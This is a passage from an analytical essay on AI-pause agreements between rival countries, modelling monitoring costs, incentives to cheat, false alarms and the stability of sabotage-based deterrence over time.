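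Matching safety research helps by making the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. Gan assumes, based on a separate simulation, that it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. Cheaper monitoring lowers the window to 3.45 months. In that case, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months. After month 31.8, both countries are due to restart before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

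These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The six-month gap and twelve-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Gan also assumes that the follower would always have twelve months to respond if the leader cheated, and that a follower that overtakes the paused leader wins a decisive victory. In the simulation, a leader that kept to the full 36-month pause would still reach the final level of AI first.

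The example also assumes milder risks than the scenario it is based on, where racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. With the scenario's risks, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that a country would rather let a cheat win than resume racing, so its threat to do so isn't believable. If racing is much safer, with a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the pause is worth less and the agreement fails almost at once.

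The general mechanism doesn't depend on these choices. If a follower's research capacity keeps growing while the leader stands still, the time to respond must keep shrinking. This strengthens MIRI's case for acting on chips. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if a pause also stopped the growth of research capacity.

In this model, when monitoring is just sufficient to deter cheating, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even at the most either country would pay for monitoring, a government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat would need about 41 months to respond, more than three times as long as it has on the first day. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they wrongly reported cheating in 1 per cent of months and each report ended the pause, the pause would have a 17 per cent chance of ending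 this way by month 18.9.

A constant hazard describes this kind of failure badly. Deliberate cheating isn't worthwhile in month 3 or month 18, provided each country expects the other to comply, but by month 24 neither will pay for enough monitoring to prevent it. A forecaster who turned an expected life of 18.9 months into a hazard of about 5 per cent a month would overestimate the risk at first and greatly underestimate it later. A good record would also mislead, because eighteen months of perfect compliance would give no indication of when compliance would stop being worthwhile. However, governments can prepare for a failure expected at a particular time. Gan suggests that they could tighten the standard for detection as the pause goes on, or plan to restart earlier.

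### Lasting only a few years

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", and Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. This is a good reply to the argument that deterrence must eventually fail, because it rejects the long horizon. A hazard of 1 per cent a year makes failure nearly certain over many centuries, but over five years it costs only

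1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

The reply works only if the hazard is that low. To keep the total risk over five years below 5 per cent, the average rate would have to be no more than about one breakdown a century. If states sabotaged harmless projects as often as in the earlier illustration, the regime could easily fail within five years.

It also depends on the five years ending on time. Suppose the standoff has a 1 per cent chance of breakdown each year. If the chance of a peaceful exit is 20 per cent a year, breakdown comes first about 5 per cent of the time, but this rises to about 17 per cent if the chance of an exit is only 5 per cent a year.

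Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards accepting inspection, which would make them less likely to suffer a mistaken attack. Delaney agrees that both countries would have an interest in better verification, and thinks the deterrence regime's survival for years or decades would depend on it. But a state that believes it is winning has less reason to let inspectors in.

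The chance to arrange an exit may also pass. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only while states can see and damage each other's projects. They probably can while advanced AI requires many thousands of chips, but that may change. The projects' security would also have to be weak enough to let rival governments in and strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists out. Gan credits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, with the more general point that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary, whatever its designers intend.

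Whatever replaces the standoff will carry a risk too. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt to advanced AI development, and they think that learning to resume it safely could take decades. Suppose five years of mutual threats, with a 1 per cent chance of breakdown each year, led to a thirty-year halt with a 0.5 per cent chance of collapse each year. The chance of a breakdown at some point in those 35 years would be about 18 per cent. The transition might add a one-time risk, especially if a state saw it as the last chance to break out.

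Whether a 5 per cent risk is acceptable depends on what breaks down and what the delay achieves. That risk would be trivial for one mistaken cyberattack but very high for nuclear war within five years. The median specialist in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave about the same chance of a nuclear catastrophe over roughly two decades.

Even that could be worth accepting if the alternative were worse. Suppose an immediate race had a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and five more years of safety research would cut this to 10 per cent. The total risk of waiting, including the 5 per cent from the standoff, would then be about 14 per cent. If the research cut the danger only to 18 per cent, the total would be 22 per cent, which is higher than the risk of racing immediately.
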